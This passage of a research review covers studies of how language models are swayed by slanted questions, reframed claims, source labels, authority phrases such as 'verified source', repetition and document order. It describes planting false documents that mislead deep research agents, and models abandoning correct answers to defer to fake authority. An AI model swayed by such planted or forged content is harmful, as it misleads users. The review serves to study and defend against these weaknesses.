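Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested presuppositions without the personal stories. They wrote 54,094 slanted questions about 756 fixed cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model has to classify the problem. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones.

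The slant could enter at three levels:

- At the root level, the question names an answer, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the propositional level, the question includes a premise that favours an answer, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the store.
- At the global level, a premise comes first and the question then names an answer.

On multiple-choice questions, nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters scored 55% to 62% with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the framing favoured the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. A model that tends to agree with the user will look accurate whenever the user is right, so the higher scores don't mean the models understood those questions better.

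Naming a wrong answer seemed to lower scores much more than including a misleading premise. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.3% when the question named a wrong answer (the root level) and 76.6% when it contained a misleading premise (the propositional level). However, the misleading-premise question in the printed yes/no example still names the correct category. If the multiple-choice questions do the same, the high score may come from that hint rather than from any resistance to the premise. Larger models scored higher when the question named a wrong answer, with Llama-3.1-70B reaching 61.0%.

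Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes/no version of any case correctly. This is a strict test because each case had about 63 versions on average. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get all 63 right in only about 15% of cases. The models' average accuracy on these questions was between 52% and 61%, not much better than guessing, so the result may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the models' sensitivity to framing.

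### Frames in the documents

Most of the direct evidence on framing concerns the framing of questions, and very little isolates the framing of a retrieved page. No one seems to have reframed one of two opposing web pages, keeping its facts and stance the same, and measured the effect on a model's answer. The objective rewrites in ConflictingQA came close, but at least one also changed the facts. The closest other studies use single claims, decision scenarios and news articles.

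*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) introduces FrameRef, a collection based on 191,817 true and false claims from two fact-checking datasets. A language model rewrote each claim in five frames, and a second model rejected about 8% of the rewrites for changing the claim. The table shows how the frames changed a sentence about where the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born. The last column gives the average probability of truth that Llama-3.1-8B, after training on the task, assigned to false claims.

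| Frame | Example of the wording | Probability for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "was born in Dallas, Texas" | 0.529 |
| Authoritative | "According to a widely recognized authority on historical figures" | 0.569 |
| Consensus | "It is widely acknowledged that" | 0.618 |
| Emotional | "the legendary blues guitarist" | 0.592 |
| Prestige | "A renowned blues guitarist" | 0.495 |
| Sensationalist | "Blasting onto the music scene" | 0.431 |

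The consensus frame raised the probability by about nine points, and the sensationalist frame lowered it by about ten. But this model was only slightly better than guessing at telling true claims from false ones, so it had little knowledge that could offset the effect of the wording. The rewrites also add information, such as that Vaughan played the blues, which the original sentence doesn't mention. An authority's support and wide agreement would also be evidence for a claim if they were real.

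To test whether the frames affected people, the researchers collected 2,400 judgments, half of them on false claims. Acceptance of false claims varied with the frame (p = 0.038), but acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably (p = 0.23). The evidence for an effect is fairly weak, because only one of the two tests reached significance, and only just. Among people who knew a topic well, acceptance of false claims was clearly above 50% for the emotional and prestige frames, but it was also 66% for the plain original wording, so the comparison with 50% doesn't show that either frame was more persuasive than that wording.

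Unlike FrameRef, *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary paraphrases as a control for its reframed scenarios, in which a model had to choose between two options. In three small open models, framing a scenario around a particular value changed 36% to 47% of decisions, while paraphrasing changed 18% to 22%. More vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did.

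The effect of the value frames is probably exaggerated, because they always pushed the model towards the option it had rejected, whereas the paraphrases did not favor either option. The value frames may also change the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reasonable person might decide differently about removing the second post.

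The evidence closest to search results comes from a study of news headlines. Zhou and Zhang wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four Chinese models to rate how severe each event was on a five-point scale. Compared with a neutral headline, an emotional one raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, so emotion may not account for the whole increase. The models rated events with emotional headlines as more severe even though they also rated those headlines as more misleading.

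Adding the article's text reduced the effect on severity ratings by 54% to 80%, so a system that reads only headlines or short snippets is probably more vulnerable to framing than one that reads whole articles. This could matter most for health questions, because in a survey of 63,926 headlines, Zhou and Zhang classed 25.2% of those on health as strongly framed, a higher share than for any other subject. However, the models only rated severity, and didn't have to answer a contested question or weigh one article against another.

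A model might also pass on an article's framing when it rewrites the article. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) made 540 slanted versions of 60 English news articles by adding evaluative words, changing which person or group a sentence foregrounds, or moving information higher or lower in the article. Liu then asked three models to identify the slant and write a neutral version. The models kept most of the facts (a score of about 0.84 out of 1) but reversed only 4% to 7% of the recorded changes. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, it reversed only 7.1% of them.

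The models did not have the original articles, so some of their rewrites may have been neutral without restoring the original wording or order. This applies especially to the order of information, where they reversed the fewest changes, between 1% and 4%. A model can detect a loaded adjective from the text alone, but the text gives no obvious sign of which fact the reporter originally put first.

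## Named sources and source style

Two pages can present the same facts in the same way and still deserve different amounts of trust because different people wrote them. A model may be able to identify the source from a source label, which is an explicit statement of who published or said something, such as "FDA" above a paragraph or "reuters.com" in an address. Without a label, the only evidence is source style, the features of a text that suggest what kind of source it came from. A paragraph on aspartame with a hazard ratio and a confidence interval reads like part of a journal article, even if it comes from someone's blog.

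The ConflictingQA experiments could test only source style. Wan and colleagues edited the prose of anonymous passages, and any author names they added were fictitious and so had no reputation. Adding references and technical language did not help, but this is weak evidence that models ignore sources, because the models had hardly any sources to respond to. Schuster and colleagues likewise describe that work as a study of "what (but not whose)" evidence models find convincing.

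### A ranking of invented sources

Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, varied the source label and removed style altogether in their pairs of conflicting tables. They invented the sources as well as the facts, since a name like *The New York Times* would bring in whatever a model had read about that newspaper. They named newspapers by putting fictional places into common patterns such as "The ... Herald", and named government agencies similarly. The social media users had handles like @GrantedMortal7505, and the people had common American names not shared by anyone with a Wikipedia article.

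All 13 open models preferred a table with any of these sources to one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, government agencies ranked first overall, newspapers second, and individuals (named people and social media users) last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Each model's preferences were transitive, so a model that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to people also preferred agencies to people.

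All the models also tended to side with the more popular source, whether that was the newspaper with the larger circulation or the user with more followers. Other characteristics had only weak effects, with most models slightly favouring local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people. Some research has found that human readers consider men more credible than women, so the models' preference for women doesn't simply reproduce human judgments.

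The conflicting details in each pair of tables were equally plausible, so these results show how models choose between equally plausible claims. A label might have much less influence against a page with clearly better evidence. The ranking is also an average over invented cases, and real cases can differ. For example, Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

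The ranking proved easy to overturn. The researchers set one table from a government agency against the same social media claim in three arrangements:

| Social media side | Average change in the source preference score (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 | All models sided with social media |
| One table with both users' names above it | 6.17 | Models kept their preference for the agency |
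| The same user's table shown twice | 30.04 | All models sided with social media |

Repeating one user's table had about five times the effect of adding a second user's name, even though only a second user's agreement is evidence, and it may be weak evidence. The models responded mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to assess the credibility of the sources and to disregard "simple repetition" reduced the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

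Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and trained a copy of it (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). The student had to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. The training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

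D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher's original source preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

The researchers trained the student only on newspapers and people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. Together, the training and a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when an agency competed with an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the agency competed with a social media user, repetition had about ten times as much influence before training as the difference between the two sources (33.2 points compared with 3.4). Afterward, the effect of repetition fell to 7.2 points and the preference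 for the agency rose to 9.1.

These repeated tables were exact copies, which a search system could easily delete. Web pages more often repeat each other in different words, and the researchers don't know whether the training would carry over to reworded copies.

### Real outlets and identical stories

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reputations of real sources affect models' judgments. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and products. The larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, had stronger preferences than the smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

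Models have a reason to choose by name in this test, because when two stories have the same content, the outlet is the only remaining clue to their journalistic standards. On the whole, models also applied a source's reputation where it was relevant. When recommending seminar readings, they chose the paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine, but only 19% for computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

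The models handled other credentials less consistently. They often treated a newspaper differently depending on whether it was described by its age in years or as "established in" the equivalent year. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the name, but only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck.

Khan and colleagues tested whether labels still matter when the texts differ. They used articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and chose one. In different runs, the researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

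Showing the outlets' names shifted the larger models' choices towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the models largely chose by name, so a right-leaning article did much better under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Because the articles hadn't changed, this is good evidence that an outlet's name can outweigh the text. But some of the skew against right-leaning articles remained with the names hidden, so the names weren't the only cause. Smaller models chose more evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

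An instruction not to favour any news source did little to change this and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist material. In a shopping task, however, asking GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Prompts may be better at adding a criterion than at removing one. Hiding the source names would remove their influence, but it would also remove information that a model should use when sources differ in quality.

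It isn't clear where these preferences come from. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared near "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. The study tested which article a model picks, and a model could pick a BBC article without adopting its position on a contested question.

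### Wrong answers credited to experts

Two studies from September 2026 measured how often an answer with a source label but no supporting text makes a model abandon a correct answer.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model first answered without any hint. It then saw the question again with a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was always the same wrong option for that question. The main measure counts only questions that the model had first got right:

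adoption rate = (switches from the right answer to option X) ÷ (valid answers to questions first answered correctly)

The table gives this rate as a percentage for each claimed source.

| Model | Subject expert | Most people | Student | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
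| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 18.1 |

The expert had the most influence on every model. Across all four models, the rate was 41.1% for the expert and 12.5% for the majority. The student's figures are harder to compare because the student "guessed" the answer while the others "chose" it, so the student's sentence differed in hedging as well as in source.

Four fifths of the questions were in Indian languages, where the rates were mostly higher. Averaged over the four sources, Claude's rate was 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil. The questions were not translations of each other, so some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty. Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning where they could, and a model that worked through the question first might keep more of its correct answers.

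When the expert was right, the same sentence helped the models answer 84.9% of questions correctly, compared with 49.9% when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A model that ignored experts would have avoided the errors in the table but lost this gain in accuracy.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used trivia questions that the models answered in their own words. They added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", with a wrong answer in place of X.

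| Model | Correct answers that changed to the wrong one (%) |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6 |

Such a note had almost no effect on Gemini's answers, although the researchers could extract a usable answer from only about 77% of its replies. In the five open models, a hedged version of the note changed the fewest answers and the "verified" version changed the most. In EoBench, sentences that cite an authority had a similar advantage, but they named real institutions. "The verified source" names nobody, so any web page could include the phrase.

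The researchers also tested what happened when a user claiming to be a domain expert suggested the same wrong answers. This raised Grok's rate of wrong answers by only 0.8 percentage points, while the verified source raised it by 79.6. For GPT-5.4, the user lowered the rate by 3.1 points and the source raised it by 34.5. Shapira and her co-authors found the opposite when they compared users with a neutral third party. The word "verified" may explain the difference, since it presents the answer as already checked.

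### Evidence from inside the network

As a model reads, each layer of its network represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong answer from the source, and subtracted the average for the same questions without one. The result is a direction, v, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations, h, while the model answered:

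h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part of h along v disappears and the rest stays the same. They calculated a second direction from prompts in which the user supplied the wrong answer, and tested both directions on both kinds of prompt. The figures are percentage-point changes in the rate of wrong answers.

| Model | Direction removed | Source gives the wrong answer | User gives the wrong answer |
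|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, the user direction mainly controls deference to the user, and the source direction mainly controls deference to sources. Training a model not to flatter its users might therefore leave it just as likely to defer to a web page. The separation is less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced deference to the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions contain a large shared part, which represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small part that represents who endorsed it. This would also explain why the two directions are almost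 parallel.

The researchers also tested whether the note works merely because it sounds positive and confident. They identified directions for how pleasant and how intense a text's words are, and removed those instead. This didn't reduce deference to the source, so the effect probably doesn't come from emotional tone.

Removing a similar direction for authority in general cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed a wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%, but it reduced GPT-OSS's rate only from 59.9% to 44.0%. The altered models were not tested on whether they still accepted correct information from sources, so the improvement could partly come from relying less on all external information.

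### Authority, evidence and track record

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the authority of a source and the strength of its evidence separately for 12 health claims, including one about artificial sweeteners. Four models rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then rated it again after seeing a counter-claim. The counter-claim's source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4), and its evidence ranged from a 24-person pilot study (level 1) to a large randomised trial (level 4).

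They summarise the results with a measure called trust elasticity:

trust elasticity = (points moved towards the counter-claim) ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

The average was close to zero for clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were immune to persuasion on these claims, but their unadjusted figures contradict this. All four models shifted by one to two points on the clearly false claims when the source was the WHO. The average hides these shifts because the measure makes large shifts look small when the source is strong. A two-point shift scores 2 if it follows a Reddit user with a pilot study, but only 0.125 (2 ÷ 16) if it follows the WHO with a randomised trial.

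Authority also mattered when the evidence was weak. With the weaker kinds of study, GPT-4o usually moved further for a professor or the WHO than for a Reddit user or dietitian. This happened in at least three quarters of the comparisons for 10 of the 12 claims. The size of these shifts is hard to interpret because the evidence didn't always support the counter-claim. One counter-claim was that blue-light glasses do not reduce eye strain, but the strongest evidence reported a causal link between the glasses and eye strain.

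A track record is usually a better reason to trust a source than its title. Ravikiran and Vohra gave models wrong answers attributed to "a source that is correct N% of the time", with N set to 20, 50 or 90. Gemma adopted 1.3% of these answers at 20, 8.8% at 50 and 58.6% at 90, while Claude adopted 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed between 7.0% and 9.6%. Qwen3-32B adopted more than a quarter of the answers at every level, even when the source was described as correct only 20% of the time.

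Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested newer models on scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has been right more often in the past. They then exchanged the two histories and left everything else the same:

effect of history = P(choosing B when B's source has the better record) − P(choosing B when A's source has the better record)

In separate prompts, they asked which source had the better record.

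| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of history (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but they varied widely in whether they used this information. GPT-6 Sol's result is close to ideal, since it makes sense to choose the source with the better record when the two don't otherwise differ. GPT-5.4 barely responded to track records in either study, yet the phrase "verified source" changed almost half of its correct trivia answers. Apparently, it gave more weight to claims of reliability than to figures on past accuracy.

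### Register as a sign of authority

A text's style can suggest an authoritative source even when no source is labelled. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an article in a trade publication, describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in which 20 models had to identify false medical information in three kinds of text. These were real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, 140 posts containing health rumours from public forums, and simulated cases.

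Language models accepted false claims in almost 47% of prompts with discharge notes but 9% of those with Reddit posts, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference to the notes' apparent authority.

The design doesn't isolate that cause, because each kind of text contained different false claims. One discharge note recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, while one of the forum posts recommended rectal garlic. The forum rumours circulated widely, so the models' training data probably included rebuttals of many of them. A single false line is also harder to spot among pages of accurate clinical detail than in a short post devoted to it. Putting the same false sentence in both a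 note and a post would separate these explanations.

In another part of the study, the researchers did keep the content fixed, rewording the prompt around ten logical fallacies. An appeal to authority made the models more likely to accept the false claim overall. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%, according to ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. In FrameRef, by contrast, the words "it is widely acknowledged that" made false claims seem more likely to be true. The instruction to look for misinformation may have made the models more likely to reject claims backed by popular opinion, a familiar sign of a rumour, but not claims backed by doctors.

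Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, come closer to separating the effect of a source's style from the effect of its name. They tested deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, on 100 tasks. For each task, a language model wrote documents supporting the same false conclusion, and the researchers varied the institution each document named and its writing style. Adding one such document raised the average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

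| What varied | Version | Reports adopting the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Institution (all in the style of a paper) | High authority | 61.0 |
| | Medium authority | 57.7 |
| | Low authority | 46.2 |
| Style (all from high-authority institutions) | Research paper | 61.0 |
| | Blog | 53.0 |
| | News article | 44.0 |
| | Social media post | 37.5 |

Both the named source and the style of a document affected how often it misled the agents, and style had the larger effect. A research paper from an obscure institution misled them more often than a social media post from a prestigious one. Surprisingly, blogs misled them more often than news articles did, which doesn't fit a simple ranking by prestige. The styles may have different effects because they also differ in content. A document written as a research paper probably describes methods and results, even if they are invented, whereas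 a social media post has room for little more than the conclusion.

Before the experiment, five models with search tools had checked every document and judged it misleading. But agents running on some of the same models adopted the documents' conclusions while writing their reports. As with track records, models that could recognise an unreliable source didn't always act on that judgement.

These results are hard to reconcile with ConflictingQA, where references and technical language did not make passages more convincing to models. But the false documents were complete texts written for the task, while Wan and colleagues rewrote existing passages in technical language, which removed some of the question's wording. To convince a model, a fake research paper may need to imitate the content of a real one as well as its vocabulary.

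### Machine-written passages

Language models write a growing share of the web, and their smooth, orderly prose is a distinct source style. According to Schuster and colleagues, a 2024 study by Tan and others found that models prefer text generated by a language model when documents conflict. Amirshahi and colleagues also found that misleading health pages they had a model write harmed models' answers far more than real misleading pages did. But greater relevance to the question could account for much of the advantage. Showing a preference for machine prose itself would require comparing it with human passages written to answer the same questions equally clearly.

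Simply telling a model that it wrote a text seems to make little difference. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated identical text about 0.10 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own. They corrected every wrong answer in the comparison with either label.

There is more evidence about the search step. Many search systems use dense retrievers, the models that compare vectors. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation for why such retrievers often favour machine-written passages. Retrievers learn from examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and the relevant ones tend to have lower perplexity and more specific vocabulary. Machine-written passages have the same two properties. The usual measure of how specific a word is, inverse document frequency, has a simple basic form:

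inverse document frequency = log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the retrievers tended to give higher scores to passages with lower perplexity and more specific words, meaning words that appear in fewer documents ("aspartame" rather than "drink"). A retriever that has learned to favour such passages will also tend to favour text from language models, even if nobody intended this.

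A retriever's preference for human-written or machine-written text depends on its training data. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the retriever Contriever strongly favoured human text after training on human-written passages (a score of +96.4, where positive scores indicate a preference for human text). After training on machine-written versions of the same collection, it favoured machine text (−49.7). As machine-written pages spread, retrievers trained on the web could favour them more.

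Older search methods that match individual words can have a similar bias if a model also writes the query. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that these methods tended to rank machine-written documents higher when a language model had rephrased the question. Many search assistants write their own queries, so a machine-written page may have an advantage before the answering model reads it.

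### When to trust a label

Deferring to a source can be the right response even when the source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a model gives option A on a four-option question a probability of 60% and option B 5%, so the odds are 12 to 1 for A over B. A source then chooses B. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it chooses B 27 times in 30 when B is correct and once in 30 when A is correct. Its choice therefore multiplies the odds for B by 27, making them 27 to 12, or 2.25 to 1, and the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, its choice multiplies the odds for B by 3, and A is still ahead by 4 to 1.

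Gemma and Claude followed roughly this pattern when the stated reliability rose from 50% to 90%, but Qwen3-32B did not. Many of the switches these studies count as failures may therefore have been reasonable, given the information the models had. But the calculation assumes that the source is right 90% of the time, and the models' only evidence for this was an unsupported sentence.

Anyone can put "according to a verified source" on a web page, or have a language model rewrite a rumour as a research paper. Names can be imitated too. Khan and colleagues found that models generally treat an outlet's name, web address and social media handles alike when these look similar, and they warn that an impostor could exploit this. GPT-4.1 Nano's difficulty with @apfactcheck suggests that models might even prefer a fake account with a more recognisable handle to the real one.

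A source label is therefore more reliable when the search system supplies it than when it appears only in the passage's text. The system has the address from which it fetched the page, and a stranger can't easily publish at "fda.gov", but anyone can write "World Health Organization" in a passage. A model that receives both as plain text may give them similar weight.

A genuine label can also mislead. Schuster and colleagues caution that no ranking of sources is right in every context, since lobbyists can influence institutions and people outside those institutions sometimes know more about a subject. A model that trusts institutions over individuals might rank the official-sounding International Sweeteners Association above an independent scientist, especially if the excerpt leaves out the association's member companies, as the ConflictingQA excerpt does.

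## Repetition, order and balance among several results

Most of the experiments on wording and sources gave a model either one document or two conflicting documents. A search system usually supplies more, some of which support the same answer or repeat each other. The model's answer may therefore depend on how many pages take each side and where they appear in the input.

A wording effect found in a two-document test might not carry over to a larger set of results. Suppose each page adds 1 unit of evidence for its side, and persuasive wording raises this to 1.2. With one page on each side, the side with the persuasive page wins by 1.2 to 1. Now suppose six pages deny that aspartame causes cancer and four affirm it. Even if all four affirming pages are worded persuasively, their total is 4.8, still less than 6. Under these assumptions, wording decides the answer only when the two sides have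 nearly equal numbers of pages.

Models may not add up evidence in this way. They might count a repeated page twice, favour the first result, or keep their prior answer regardless of what the pages contain.

### Nine documents per question

Naphade built GroupQA to study sets of documents. It contains 1,635 yes/no questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and 15,058 web documents, an average of 9.2 per question. The method closely followed that of ConflictingQA. GPT-4o generated the questions, paired Google searches found documents for the two sides, and two models labelled each document's stance. The tested models saw only the most relevant paragraph of each document, without its web address or date.

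The two sides are almost equal in number, with an average of 4.54 "yes" and 4.67 "no" documents per question. The paired searches probably contributed to this balance, and an ordinary search could return a more lopsided set. About three quarters of the documents were labelled weak, meaning they had few citations and little expert testimony. Some paragraphs make no argument. For example, one "no" document on whether the diamond industry helps mining regions is a bibliography entry for an article about diamond mining and rice farming in Liberia.

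Naphade first recorded the prior answers of four models, then tested how often documents changed them. In one test, on 200 of the questions, the model received up to ten documents, all opposing its prior answer. These were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Answers changed, all questions (%) | Changed by distinct opposing documents (%) | Changed by opposing paraphrases (%) | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
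|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1 | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5 | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4 | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

With the full sets of documents, the models' answers matched the majority of the documents on 68% to 73% of the questions. Much of this agreement must have existed already, so it does not by itself show that the models follow the majority. Llama-3.1-70B matched the majority on 69% of the questions but changed only 12.1% of its answers after reading the documents, so it must have agreed with the majority on at least 57% of the questions beforehand.

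### Repeating one document

In all four models, paraphrases of one document changed more answers than distinct documents did. However, when distinct documents did change an answer, fewer were needed on average. Both results can hold because the average includes only questions on which the answer changed. An answer that changes only after the seventh paraphrase raises both the share of changed answers and the average number of paraphrases needed.

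Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for agreement, but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The average GroupQA question has fewer than five documents on each side, so many questions would run out of distinct documents well before ten, whereas a language model can keep producing paraphrases. The Llama-3.1-70B results fit this explanation, since distinct documents were more effective when the model had read only one or two, and paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. The gap for Llama is also fairly small, at about 14 of the 200 questions.

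Even so, the later paraphrases must have had some effect, because otherwise the average number needed would be 1. That effect may have come from repetition or from differences in wording. GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases with instructions to vary the wording significantly, so a model that saw ten versions had ten chances to encounter wording that worked on it. Testing ten exact copies would have separated these explanations. Schuster and colleagues did use exact copies, and found that repeating a social media user's table reversed the models' preference for a government agency.

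The "illusory truth effect" is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly, and Naphade applies the term to these results. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the comparison more directly. They put 100 statements into simulated news feeds, repeated some of them, and collected 336,000 ratings of how true, important, interesting and positive the statements were. An illusory truth effect should raise the truth ratings in particular, while mere familiarity should raise all four.

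Only one of the four models, Gemma-3-4B, showed the illusory truth effect. Repetition raised all of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose slightly while some of its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't rise, and its responses to repeated content were, if anything, mildly sceptical. These are small models tested on social media posts, so the results don't rule out a stronger effect in search, but they are a reason not to assume that every model treats repetition as evidence.

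### When the results already disagree

In another GroupQA test, Naphade first gave the models one document on each side, then added more documents against the prior answer. The models changed their answers less often than before and needed more evidence to do so. Repetition also had less influence. Llama-3.1-70B now responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, although the smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases.

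This is a more realistic test for contested questions, because a search will often return at least one page from each side. It also suggests that the first test exaggerates the danger of repetition by leaving out opposing pages. When asked, the models detected the disagreement at least 89.8% of the time. They were less accurate at assigning a stance to each document (at least 76.2%), especially when almost all the documents took the same side.

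### Order

With one document on each side, all four models were more likely to keep their prior answer if the document supporting it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, putting that document first raised the probability of keeping the answer by 3.5%, a fairly small effect.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested longer lists. They gave 11 models 1,500 factual questions with between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages, in the search system's order, in reverse and at random. Average accuracy was similar in all three orders. To find out whether individual answers changed, they calculated:

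order robustness = average of (1 − 2 × standard deviation of correctness across the orders)

A question scores 1 if the model gets it right in all three orders or wrong in all three. If the model is right in only two, the standard deviation is 0.47 and the question scores 0.06. An overall score of 0.9 therefore means that order changes whether the model is right on about 11% of questions, and a score of 0.8 means about 21%. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 0.9 and the other models above 0.8. Order can therefore change whether a model gets a particular question right while barely affecting its average accuracy.

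Models may give extra weight to whatever is next to the question, which would explain why the two studies found different positions to be best. GroupQA put the question before the documents and found an advantage for the first one. Most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested did better with the top-ranked passage last, which put it closest to the question.

Not every model does this. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave models a question followed by one useful document hidden among 12, 20 or 30 misleading or irrelevant ones. The position of the useful document made little difference to GPT-4.1-mini. The number of other documents mattered much more for some models than for others. With the useful document first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 other documents to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

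### Arguments against a prior answer

How far a set of results can move a model's answer also depends on how firm that answer was beforehand. For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 contested issues from ProCon.org, with 517 arguments in favour and 498 against. People wrote these arguments and supported them with citations, so they are generally stronger than GroupQA's web paragraphs. Five models answered questions on every issue. Another four, from the GPT-4o and Grok 3 families, answered questions on only ten issues on which the first five disagreed strongly.

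The models answered under four kinds of condition:

- **Baseline:** no arguments.
- **One-sided:** arguments for only one side.
- **Clear and convincing:** three arguments for one side and one for the other.
- **Balanced:** the same number of arguments for each side.

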